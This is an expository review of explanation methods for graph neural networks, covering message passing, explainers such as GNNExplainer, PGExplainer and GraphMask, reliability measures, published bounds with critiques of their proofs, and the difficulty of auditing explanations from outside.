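# The reliability of explanation methods for graph neural networks

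## What an explainer does and what reliability would mean

A graph consists of nodes and edges, each of which connects a pair of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge means that one paper cites another. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. Cora, a citation network that researchers often use to test new methods, has 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, and each paper has 1,433 features that show which words it contains.

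A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network in which each node of a graph repeatedly updates its numbers by combining those of its neighbours. The network uses the final numbers to predict something, such as the subject of a paper or whether a molecule causes mutations. The prediction results from a long series of multiplications and additions, and nobody can tell by looking at them which atoms or citations it depended on. An explainer is a method that scores or selects the nodes, edges or features behind a GNN's prediction, and the part of the graph that it marks as important is the explanation subgraph. Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning that the user applies them to a trained model without changing it.

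*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for wanting such a tool: it can increase trust in a model, make decisions that bear on fairness, privacy or safety more transparent, and help practitioners find systematic mistakes before they deploy the model. These benefits depend on the explanation being right about the model, because a developer with a wrong explanation may spend weeks on a fault that doesn't exist.

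### Message passing

Most GNNs follow a scheme known as message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one general form. In each round, every node $v$ collects a message from each neighbour $w$, adds the messages up, and computes new numbers for itself:

$$s_v^{\text{new}}=U\Big(s_v,\ \sum_{w\in N(v)} M(s_v,s_w,e_{vw})\Big)$$

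Here $s_v$ is the list of numbers at node $v$ before the round, $s_v^{\text{new}}$ is the list after it, $N(v)$ is the set of the node's neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge. Training determines the message function $M$ and the update function $U$, which may differ from one round to the next. To classify nodes, a classifier takes each node's final list as input. If the task concerns the whole graph, a readout function first combines the final lists of all the nodes into one, for instance by adding them.

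In a small example graph, four nodes are joined by the edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, which form a triangle with a tail. Each node has a single number as its feature. A node receives each neighbour's number as a message, and the update adds these messages to the node's own number.

| Node | Feature | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 |
| B | 0 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 7 = 13 |
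| C | 2 | 2 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 7 | 7 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 19 |
| D | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 7 = 13 |

After one round, D's 4 has reached C but not A, because A and D share no edge. It reaches A through C in the second round. In general, after $k$ rounds a node has received information from nodes up to $k$ steps away. Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph. It contains everything the model uses for that node, so an explanation can be limited to this region.

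A and D both end on 13, but the right explanation is different for each. In terms of the original features, A's final number is $3x_A+3x_B+3x_C+x_D$, so C supplied 6 of the 13, D supplied 4 and A itself 3. D's final number is $x_A+x_B+2x_C+2x_D$, and 8 of its 13 came from D itself. One can work this out by hand with four nodes and no learned weights, but not with a real model.

Three architectures recur in the literature on explainers, and they differ in how they combine the neighbours' messages. The graph convolutional network (GCN) from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) takes a normalised sum. It treats each node as one of its own neighbours and divides every message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts. With the learned weights set to 1, node A gets $1/3 + 0/3 + 2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.91, after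 one round.

The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes a weight for each neighbour from the features of both nodes and scales the weights so that they add up to one. If A gave a quarter of its attention to itself, a quarter to B and half to C, it would get 1.25. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, uses a plain sum and passes the result through a small neural network:

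$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

If $\epsilon$ is zero and the small network is left out, this is the sum in the table. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because an average loses information. If one node's neighbours hold 1 and 2 and another's hold 1, 1, 2 and 2, the two nodes have the same average and the same maximum, but their sums are 3 and 6.

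The architecture affects what it means to call an edge important. In the example, B's message to A is zero, so deleting edge A–B does not change A after one round under the plain sum. Under the GCN, the same deletion raises A from 0.91 to 1.21, because A then has fewer neighbours and the remaining messages get larger weights.

Veličković and colleagues suggested that analysing a GAT's attention weights might help with interpretation. Ying and colleagues object that an edge has the same weight whichever node's prediction is being explained, although the edge may be essential to one node's prediction and irrelevant to another's. It is also unclear which layer's weights to use.

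### How explainers produce their scores

A second toy model, the flag model, helps to tell the methods apart. The graph has the same four edges, but each node's feature is now a flag, which is 1 for B and C and 0 for A and D. The model adds up the flags of A's neighbours and caps the total at 1, so the output for A is 1 if at least one neighbour is flagged. A bank might similarly mark an account as suspicious because it has traded with a flagged account.

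**Gradients.** The earliest explainers for GNNs adapted methods from image recognition. A saliency score is the derivative of the output with respect to a feature, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes scoring a node with many features by its largest derivative in absolute value. If the GNN accepts weights on edges, the same calculation scores edges. Input×Gradient multiplies the derivative by the feature's value. For A's output of 13 in the table, saliency gives A, B and C a score of 3 each and D a score of 1, while Input×Gradient gives them 3, 0, 6 and 4. D ranks last by saliency and second by Input×Gradient. Neither ranking is a mistake, because saliency measures sensitivity while Input×Gradient measures, in a model as simple as this one, how much of the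 output the feature supplied.

In the flag model both methods fail. Two flags already exceed the cap, so a small change to either leaves the output at 1, and every derivative is zero. The usual name for this is saturation. Integrated Gradients avoids it by adding up the derivatives along a straight path from a neutral input $x'$, often all zeros, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

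In practice a finite sum replaces the integral. On the flag model the output rises during the first half of the path and stays flat during the second, so B and C each get a score of 0.5, which seems fair. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the neutral input. Zero is a natural choice for a flag, but if the features record which element an atom is, all zeros describe an atom of no element. Ying and colleagues question the use of gradients on graphs more generally, because an edge is either there or not, and a derivative describes tiny changes that no real graph can undergo.

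**Learned masks.** GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, looks for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. Its objective is the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and the subgraph $G_S$ with its features $X_S$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big)=H(Y)-H\big(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S\big)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The model is fixed, so the first term is constant, and the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is out of the question, since a graph with 40 edges has more than a trillion subsets of edges. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, a soft mask, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. In the version that explains a predicted class $y$, it minimises

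$$-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y\mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\,X=X_c\big)$$

where $A_c$ lists the edges of the computation graph and $X_c$ the features of its nodes, $M$ is the mask, $\sigma$ squeezes its entries into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A mask under which the model still gives the class a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11; one that lets it fall to 0.5 costs about 0.69. Two penalties go on top. One grows with the sum of the mask and favours small explanations, and the other, an entropy penalty, pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. At the end a threshold removes the weak edges. A second mask can select features. Setting a feature to zero would reveal nothing if its informative value happened to be zero, so the method fills in values drawn from the data instead.

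On the flag model, the output under a mask is the weight of A–B plus the weight of A–C, capped at 1. The size penalty reduces the sum of the weights to 1, and the entropy penalty then pushes one weight to 1 and the other to 0. The objective has the same value whichever edge is kept, so the edge the user sees depends on the starting values.

GNNExplainer also starts afresh for every prediction. PGExplainer, introduced by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, instead trains one small network on many predictions. For each edge, this network takes the trained GNN's final numbers for the two end nodes (and for the node under explanation, if the task is to classify nodes) and returns a score $\omega$. The score sets the probability of keeping the edge, so a score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. During training,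 the method samples subgraphs with these probabilities, using a smoothing step that keeps the gradients usable. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the loss as two terms, one for the mismatch between the predictions on the sampled subgraph and on the whole graph, and one that favours sparse subgraphs. Once trained, PGExplainer can score the edges of a new graph without further fitting, but it does not score features.

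*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, which also trains one network for all predictions but can keep or drop each edge separately in each layer. An edge may matter in the first layer but not in the second. GraphMask replaces the message on a dropped edge with a learned constant, which addresses the problem in the GCN example above, where an edge mattered only because it counted towards the normalisation. Training keeps as few edges as possible while the output stays within a set tolerance of the original.

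**Surrogate models.** A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the GNN near one input, and the user reads the explanation off the simple model. GraphLIME assigns an importance coefficient to each node feature. PGM-Explainer randomly perturbs node features, records how the prediction changes, and fits a Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which) to the results. The explanation can be no better than the surrogate's imitation of the GNN, which depends on which perturbations the method tried.

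**Subgraph search.** SubgraphX searches directly over connected subgraphs up to a size limit, using Monte Carlo tree search to focus on promising branches. Its score adapts the Shapley value from game theory, which is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players might join a team. In the flag model, whichever of B and C joins first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of one half. The connectedness rule suits chemistry, where the atoms in a functional group are connected, but is less suitable when a prediction depends on two distant parts of a graph.

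**Counterfactual search** looks for the smallest change to the graph that changes the prediction. In the flag model, deleting one edge is not enough, and the smallest change is to delete both A–B and A–C. Ying and colleagues mention in passing that a node is a good counterfactual explanation if removing it sharply lowers the probability of the predicted class. From a counterfactual, a loan applicant can learn what would have to be different to change the decision, but it may leave out some of what supported that decision.

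In a self-explaining GNN, one part of the model selects a subgraph and another part predicts from it. The subgraph serves as the explanation, so the model needs no separate explainer. Because the predicting part receives only this subgraph, the explanation should be faithful by construction, but in practice it is not always faithful.

### What reliability could mean

Authors use the words for reliability loosely, and the same word can stand for different quantities in two papers. The following senses apply throughout.

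- **Faithfulness** is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used.
- **Plausibility** is how well it matches what people expect, or what a researcher planted in the data.
- **Sufficiency** means that the prediction holds when one keeps the explanation and changes the rest of the graph.
- **Necessity** means that the prediction changes when one removes or alters the explanation.
- **Perturbation stability** is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not.
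- **Repeatability** is how little it changes when one runs the same explainer again on the same input and model.
- **Sparsity** is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out.
- A **random baseline** is an explanation chosen by chance, which a useful explainer should beat.

Two well-known papers show how much usage varies. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) defines faithfulness by taking a node and slightly altered copies of it, comparing the model's output on each with its output when only the explanation remains, and averaging the differences. This measures sufficiency in the sense used above. Longa and colleagues use "fidelity" for agreement between the model's predictions on the full graph and on the explanation, and divide it into sufficiency and "comprehensiveness", which corresponds to necessity.

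Having one of these properties does not guarantee having any other, as the flag model shows. Suppose four explainers each give an explanation for why A's output is 1.

| Explanation | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Edges left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four edges | Yes | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| A–B | Yes | No, C's flag still arrives | 3 of 4 |
| A–B and A–C | Yes | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| C–D, whatever the input | No | No | 3 of 4 |

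The whole graph is a sufficient and necessary explanation, but it is uninformative because it leaves nothing out. An explainer that always returns C–D has perfect stability and repeatability and good sparsity, but it is also uninformative, because D's information does not reach A in a one-round model. An explainer that returns A–B on one run and A–C on the next gives a sufficient explanation both times but has no repeatability.

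Stability can also be undesirable. Removing C's flag is a small change that leaves the output for A at 1, but now only the edge A–B brings in a flag, where two edges did before. An explanation that follows the model should therefore change. A low stability score may mean that the explainer is erratic or that the model now relies on something else.

Plausibility and faithfulness conflict whenever a model has learned something other than what its developers intended. For example, chemists know that the nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, can make a molecule mutagenic. Suppose that the mutagenic molecules in a dataset also happen to be larger, and that a GNN trained on it has learned to count carbon atoms. An explainer that highlights the nitro group will look convincing but be wrong about the model, while one that highlights the carbons will look broken even though it could alert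 the developer to the problem.

Raw scores on any of these properties are hard to interpret without a random baseline. In the flag model, there are six ways to pick two of the four edges, and only one pair, B–C with C–D, fails to bring A a flag. A random two-edge explanation therefore passes the sufficiency test five times out of six, so an explainer that scores 83% does no better than chance. No fixed score counts as good, because the difficulty of the test depends on the model (some predictions stay the same after almost any deletion) and on how large the explanation is allowed to be. The baseline must also be the same size as the explanation it is compared with. Agarwal and colleagues use two such baselines, one that scores features at random and one that scores the edges at the target node at random, and keep the top quarter of the features or edges for every method.

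The size of an explanation is partly the evaluator's choice, because most explainers return continuous scores and the evaluator has to set a cut-off. Longa and colleagues also convert edge scores into node scores, by averaging over the edges at each node, so that they can compare methods that score edges with methods that score nodes. Test results therefore depend on these decisions as well as on the explainer.

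### Why every test uses a substitute

Nobody can directly observe a trained model's true reasons. Anyone can inspect the weights and recompute every message, but this produces a record of everything the model did. An explanation has to leave out most of that record, and there is no ground truth for which parts can be omitted.

An explainer that searches for the smallest subgraph that reproduces a prediction can miss how the model made it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. If the graph has five black edges and three blue, a single black edge is enough to produce the answer "more black", so the search returns that one edge, although the model counted all eight. They call this hindsight bias because the search starts from the known answer and finds an easy way to reach it, which may not be the way the model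 took. GraphMask guards against this by deciding whether to keep each edge from the information the model has at that point, without access to the final prediction. This makes a shortcut less likely, but it does not show how the model reached its prediction.

Every test of an explainer measures a substitute for the model's reasons for its prediction. A researcher who plants a pattern in synthetic graphs knows the rule that produced the labels, but has to assume that the model learned only that rule. Deletion tests don't need this assumption, but they measure how the model behaves on a graph with parts removed rather than on the intact graph being explained. Experts can say what makes a molecule toxic, but that is knowledge about chemistry, not about the model. Repeated runs show only whether an explainer gives consistent explanations. Even a mathematical proof holds only for the formula chosen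 to represent faithfulness.

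## What has been proved about the error of explanations

Agarwal and colleagues published what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of how reliable GNN explainers are. They chose four properties, wrote a formula for the failure of each, and derived eight upper bounds on these failures. Later researchers have proved that some explainers compute nearly the same thing, and that an outsider may need an enormous number of explanations to check whether they are genuine.

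### Four ways for an explanation to fail

An explanation $E_u$ for node $u$ consists of a feature mask $r_u$, an edge mask $R_u$, or both, and every entry is 0 or 1. Applying it sets the unimportant features of $u$ to zero and deletes the unimportant edges at $u$, while the neighbours keep all their features. The model's class probabilities for $u$ are $f(G_u)$ before masking and $f(t(E_u,G_u))$ after. $K$ is a set of altered copies of $u$, which Agarwal and colleagues make by adding noise to its features and rewiring a few of its edges.

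**Unfaithfulness** is the average distance between the two lists of probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{u'\in K}\lVert f(G_{u'})-f(t(E_u,G_{u'}))\rVert_2$$

The explanation counts as faithful if its error stays below a tiny constant $\delta$. The paper never gives $\delta$ a value, so in practice the formula measures the degree of error without setting a threshold for faithfulness.

**Instability** is the distance between the explanation for $u$ and the explanation for an altered copy of $u$ with the same model prediction. In the experiments, this distance is a normalised sum of the absolute differences between the two masks.

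**Counterfactual fairness mismatch** compares the explanation for a node $u$ with the explanation for the same node after flipping a sensitive feature such as gender. By definition, the two explanations should be similar if and only if the predictions are similar. But Agarwal and colleagues score only the distance between the explanations, and they treat lower values as better. An explainer that returns the same mask for a man and a woman therefore gets a perfect score even if the model accepts one and rejects the other.

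**Group fairness mismatch** uses statistical parity, the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\mathrm{SP}=\big|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid s=0)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid s=1)\big|$$

Suppose the model approves 70% of the male copies and 50% of the female ones, a gap of 0.20. If the approval rates on the masked graphs are 60% and 55%, the gap there is 0.05. The mismatch is 0.15, and someone who relied on the explanation would miss most of the bias.

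### A ceiling on unfaithfulness

Theorem 1 rests on the idea of a Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant $C$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $C$ times that distance. Agarwal and colleagues start from a model with one round of message passing and a classification layer:

$$h_u=\mathrm{sp}\Big(W_a x_u+W_n\sum_{v\in N(u)}x_v\Big),\qquad \hat y_u=\mathrm{softmax}(W_{fc}h_u+b)$$

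$W_a$ holds the weights for the node's own features, $W_n$ those for its neighbours, and $W_{fc}$ those of the classification layer. Softplus (sp) is a smooth version of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax turns the final scores into probabilities.

Suppose the explanation masks features only. It removes the part $(1-r_u)\circ x_u$ from the input. Multiplying by $W_a$ can lengthen this change by at most a factor $\lVert W_a\rVert$, the norm of the matrix. Softplus can lengthen it by at most its Lipschitz constant $C_{sp}$, the classification layer by $\lVert W_{fc}\rVert$, and softmax by $C_{sm}$. Multiplying these factors gives a limit on how far the probabilities can move:

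$$\lVert\hat y_u-\hat y_u^{E}\rVert_2\ \le\ \underbrace{C_{sm}\,\lVert W_{fc}\rVert\,C_{sp}\,\lVert W_a\rVert}_{\gamma}\ \lVert(1-r_u)\circ x_u\rVert_2$$

For an edge mask, $W_n$ takes the place of $W_a$, and the change is the difference in what the neighbours contribute. With $\Delta$ for the change in either case, averaging over the copies gives the theorem:

$$\text{unfaithfulness}\ \le\ \gamma\,\frac{1+|K|}{|K|}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

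The fraction appears because the proof counts the original node once more on top of the $|K|$ copies. The fraction approaches 1 as $|K|$ grows.

With ten copies and a change of 0.3, the ceiling is $1.1\times0.3=0.33$ times $\gamma$. That is 0.66 if $\gamma$ is 2, and 6.6 if $\gamma$ is 20. A ceiling of 6.6 rules nothing out, because two lists of probabilities can be at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart (the distance between complete certainty in one class and complete certainty in another). In this example, the ceiling rules something out only when $\gamma$ is below about 4.3. Real models can easily exceed that, since $\gamma$ is a product with a factor for every layer. Three message-passing layers and a classification layer, each with a weight norm of 3, give 81 before the constants for softplus and softmax are included.

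The proof also has two gaps. When they sum over the noisy copies, Agarwal and colleagues replace a sum of lengths with the length of the sum, which is never larger and can be smaller: steps of +1 and −1 have a total length of 2 but add up to 0. This error matters little when the noise is small compared with the features, but it can make the theorem false when the noise is large. In Cora, the 1,433 word features of a paper are all 0 or 1. Suppose a mask keeps a quarter of them, 358, including every word in the paper. The mask then removes only zeros, so $\Delta$ and the ceiling are both zero. But the noise in the experiments alters each feature with a probability of 0.1, so about 107 of the removed features become non-zero in every copy. Masking them will generally change the probabilities, so the true unfaithfulness is above the ceiling.

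The extension to deeper models also has a gap for feature masks, because the formula multiplies the self-weights $W_a$ of all the layers but leaves out the routes by which a node's features travel to a neighbour and back. In the earlier example with four nodes, A's feature counted three times in its final number after two rounds: once directly, once through B and once through C. The formula includes only the direct route, so it understates the effect of deleting the feature by a factor of three. Both gaps are easy to repair, the first by averaging the removed length over the copies and the second by counting every route, but both repairs raise the ceiling.

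### Stability and fairness

The stability theorems cover one explainer from each of three families. VanillaGrad, their name for the plain gradient, satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla_{x_{u'}}f-\nabla_{x_u}f\rVert_p\ \le\ \gamma_3\,\lVert x_{u'}-x_u\rVert_p$$

where, for a single message-passing layer, $\gamma_3=\lVert y-\hat y\rVert\,\lVert W_{fc}\rVert\,\lVert W_a\rVert^2$. The factor $\lVert y-\hat y\rVert$ is the distance between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. It enters because the proof differentiates the training loss and not the class score, and it makes the ceiling lowest where the model is confident and right.

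This theorem requires softplus because the slope of softplus changes gradually. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so an arbitrarily small change in a feature can alter the gradient by a fixed amount. The flag model from the previous section has a similar jump. If flags could take fractional values, each neighbour's derivative would be 1 when the flags total 0.99 and 0 when they total 1.01. The models in the experiments use ReLU, so Theorem 2 does not strictly apply to them.

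In GraphMask, an edge's score changes by at most a constant times the change in the representations of its two end nodes. The constant comes from the weights of GraphMask's scoring network. But GraphMask then converts the score into a decision to keep or drop the edge, and a very small change in a score near the cut-off can reverse that decision.

GraphLIME uses one table to record how similar each pair of nodes is in a given feature and another to record how similar their predictions are. The feature's importance coefficient depends on how well the first table accounts for the second. Theorem 4 of Agarwal and colleagues bounds the change in the coefficient by a constant times a term for the noise. The proof requires the matrix of noise factors to be positive definite, which means that every nonzero vector must give a positive result, but they check only a vector of ones. For two nodes with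 a noise factor of 1.1, the vector $(1,1)$ gives a positive result, but $(1,-1)$ gives $1+1-2.2=-0.2$. Factors above 1 arise whenever the noise brings two nodes' values closer together, so the proof doesn't cover such noise.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which does not deal with GNNs, gives a general stability bound in which the drift of an explanation is at most the product of the output's sensitivity to the input and the explanation's sensitivity to the output. A simple linear model reaches this bound exactly, so a tighter bound needs further assumptions about the model or the explainer.

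Theorems 5 to 7 apply the stability bounds to counterfactual fairness. Flipping a 0/1 feature changes the input by exactly 1, so the upper bound for VanillaGrad becomes $\gamma_3$. The bound for GraphMask again depends on the change in the representations. The bound for GraphLIME is also flawed because the proof of Theorem 4 drops the square of the noise on the assumption that the noise is tiny, but Theorem 7 sets the noise to 1 or −1.

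A short argument shows that Theorem 8, on group fairness, holds for any explainer. Suppose masking changes the predicted class for 5% of the copies in one group and 10% in the other. The groups' rates of positive predictions can then change by at most 5 and 10 percentage points, so the gap between them can change by at most 15 points. The published proof is longer and equates two upper bounds on the same quantity, which need not be equal. The theorem links group fairness to faithfulness, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.87 that Agarwal and colleagues found between the two kinds of error in their experiments.

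### The check on the German credit graph

Agarwal and colleagues compared their ceilings with measured values on one dataset, the German credit graph. Its 1,000 nodes represent customers of a German bank, and its edges join customers with similar credit applications. The model classifies customers as good or bad risks with about 70% accuracy. It uses two layers of GraphSAGE, an architecture with separate weights for a node and its neighbours.

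None of the nine methods exceeded its upper bound for unfaithfulness or group fairness mismatch. VanillaGrad, GraphMask and GraphLIME also stayed below their bounds for the other two properties. The paper calls its bounds tight because they are about ten times closer to the measured values than a cruder worst-case bound is. The worst-case bound is a weak comparison, although GNNExplainer's measured unfaithfulness does nearly equal the paper's bound.

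They also ranked the nine methods, two of which are random baselines, by ceiling and by measured unfaithfulness, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 ($p=0.03$). With so few methods, the estimate is rough (the approximate 95% interval is 0.1 to 0.9). Some correlation was to be expected. All nine methods explain the same trained model, so $\gamma$ differs only between feature masks and edge masks, and the order of the ceilings mostly reflects how much each mask removes. A mask that removes more will usually change the prediction more. The correlation supports this, but it is not evidence that the explanations with low ceilings identified what the model relied on.

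An upper bound of this type cannot show that an explanation is good. The whole graph is uninformative as an explanation, yet it has $\Delta=0$ and a bound of zero. A model whose weights are close to zero has a low bound for every mask, because its output hardly depends on its input. The derivation also does not depend on how the explainer chose its mask, so the inequality holds for a random mask too. On this graph, randomly chosen edges had a measured unfaithfulness of 0.049, compared with 0.046 for GNNExplainer.

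The bound is also of little use for judging a particular explanation. Computing it requires the model's weights and the mask, and anyone who has both can run the model on the masked graph and measure the error directly. The bound is more useful to a developer designing a model, since it suggests that limiting the weights will limit the error a mask of a given size can produce.

### Explainers that compute nearly the same thing

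For linear models, equalities can replace the upper bounds. *GRAFT* (2026) proves this for models such as a single-layer GCN, with all zeros as the neutral input for Integrated Gradients. Deleting a set of features lowers the class score by exactly the sum of their Integrated Gradients scores, and keeping only that set raises the class score above its neutral level by the same amount, so necessity and sufficiency are equal. They differ in the flag model, which is not linear. B has a score of 0.5, but deleting B's flag leaves the output unchanged, and keeping only B's flag raises it by 1.

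*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar relations among methods that score edges. It gives every edge a weight $\omega$, which is 1 in the original graph, and defines the edge gradient as the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. It compares this gradient with occlusion, which is the drop in the output from deleting the edge, and with the mask that GNNExplainer learns. Most of the proofs concern binary classification by a GNN that sums the messages from each node's neighbours and has no bias terms.

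With a single linear layer, the output for a node is the sum of its neighbours' contributions. Suppose a node has four neighbours that contribute 3, 0.1, −2 and 0. The total is 1.1, so the model predicts the positive class with probability 0.75. GNNExplainer's objective is highest when the explanation keeps every edge with a positive contribution and drops every edge with a negative one. The table shows the result with a size penalty of 0.001 per edge, which also removes the edge that contributes 0.

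| Neighbour | Edge gradient | GNNExplainer's mask | Mask with the target class reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GNNExplainer thus returns the sign of the gradient but not its size, so P and Q look equally important. It also gives R and S the same score, although R is strong evidence against the prediction and S has no effect. R appears in the explanation if the user asks GNNExplainer to explain the opposite class, which He, Mishne and colleagues propose as a remedy.

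When only P and Q remain, the output rises to 3.1 and the probability to 0.96, so the model's confidence is much higher on the explanation than on the graph. The formula of Agarwal and colleagues gives an unfaithfulness of about 0.29 for the node itself. GNNExplainer has optimized its objective perfectly here, so the error comes from the objective.

For deeper models, the result requires an edge's gradient to keep the same sign for every value of $\omega$ between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer's objective is then highest at $\omega=1$ if the gradient is positive and at $\omega=0$ if it is negative. The proof considers each edge separately with the other weights fixed, while GNNExplainer adjusts all the weights together. The entropy penalty has little effect on this result, because the weights start at about one half on average, where the penalty has no slope, and the penalty then speeds up each weight's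 movement in the direction of its first step.

A second result shows that edge gradients equal occlusion scores in linear networks. It applies to layerwise explanations, such as GraphMask's, which give an edge a separate weight in each layer. The output of a linear network is a sum over routes from the input nodes to the target, and each route crosses one edge per layer. The output is therefore linear in the weight of an edge in a given layer, and the slope, which is the edge's gradient, equals the drop in output from deleting the edge in that layer. Deleting any set of edges from the same layer lowers the output by exactly the sum of their gradients, which is a much stronger guarantee than an upper bound.

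The guarantee does not hold for edges of the input graph, because each edge is present in every layer. In a three-layer network, a route can run from C to A, back to C and to A again. The weight $\omega$ of the edge from C to A then enters the route's contribution as $\omega^2$, which has a slope of 2 at $\omega=1$, while deleting the edge reduces $\omega^2$ by 1. For networks with ReLU, the guarantee also requires the assumption that each unit is active independently of the others and with the same probability, so that the network behaves like a linear one on average. Training makes units depend on one another, so for a real model this is an approximation of unknown quality.

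He, Mishne and colleagues also found relations between newer methods:

- EiG-Search scores edges and then builds a subgraph from the best ones. With its usual settings, its score for a single edge is the same as occlusion, for any GNN.
- GOAt splits the output into many small products and shares each among its factors. The products equal the scores that an older gradient method, GNN-GI, gives to individual routes through the network. The proof leaves out GOAt's later corrections for bias terms and activations.

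To test the link with GNNExplainer, they built a baseline called Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They compared masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional. In their simplest task, each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest grey, and a one-layer linear model predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The average similarity between Positive Gradients and GNNExplainer was 0.998. When they subtracted the mask for the reversed class from the original mask, the result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. This task favours that comparison because one red neighbour counts about as much as another, so keeping only the sign loses little. For the four neighbours in the table, the same subtraction gives a similarity of only 0.82.

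In a harder task, where a four-layer model predicts how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one, the similarity between Positive Gradients and GNNExplainer fell to 0.85. This should be compared with a baseline, since a mask that keeps every edge can also score well. If 72% of the edges have positive gradients, the full mask has the same similarity of 0.85 with Positive Gradients. The comparisons include a full mask and random masks. On the same task, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion were very similar in all four layers, even though the model was not linear.

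He, Mishne and colleagues trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers on eight real datasets. They varied each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 to see whether its gradient changed sign. For node classification, the gradient changed sign for only a small percentage of edges, so the theorem's condition usually held. For graph classification, it changed sign for almost all edges, so the theorem does not support the resemblance they still observed between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients. They suggest that GNNExplainer's penalties may account for this resemblance.

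These relations matter to anyone who runs several explainers and trusts a result because they agree. If GNNExplainer and edge gradients select the same bonds in a molecule, the agreement may simply follow from the mathematical relations between the methods, in which case the user has little more evidence than one method alone would give. The analysis does not cover explainers such as PGExplainer, which train one network to explain many predictions. Extending it to them remains future work.

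### Checking explanations from outside

The results so far assume access to the model. When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person receives only a decision and an explanation, and the bank may have reasons to make the explanation look better than the truth. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many pairs of decisions and explanations an auditor would need to detect a mismatch. They studied classifiers on ordinary numerical data, not graphs.

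In this framework, an explanation of a data point $x$ is a region around $x$ together with a simple rule that should imitate the classifier inside the region. "Applicants with an income within 5% of yours and the same debts are refused" is one such explanation. The local loss is the share of data in the region on which the rule and the classifier disagree. An auditor chooses a tolerance, say 10%, and tries to estimate how many of the explanations have a local loss above it. The auditor sees only $n$ randomly drawn points, with the classifier's decision and the explanation for each.

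The number of data points $n$ that an auditor needs depends on $\lambda$, the smallest share of the data that falls inside any explanation's region. To test a rule, the auditor needs other points in the same region, and these are rare if the region is small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that if $n$ is below roughly $1/\lambda$, then for every auditing procedure there are a classifier and an explainer on which it fails with probability at least one third. This holds even if every region is a box and every rule is constant on its box. They also prove that, for fixed tolerances, a number of points proportional to $1/\lambda$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The procedure that achieves this splits the data into two parts and uses one to check the explanations given for the other.

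They give an example to show how small $\lambda$ can get. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier puts the middle sphere in one class and the outer and inner spheres in the other. They interpret a gradient explanation as a linear rule that applies within a ball. For any such explanation of a point on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. With 10 features, that limit is one point in 19,683. With 27, the number of features in the German credit graph, it is about one in 2.5 trillion. The example is artificial, and for real data they argue only informally that regions are tiny, relying mainly on explanations of images.

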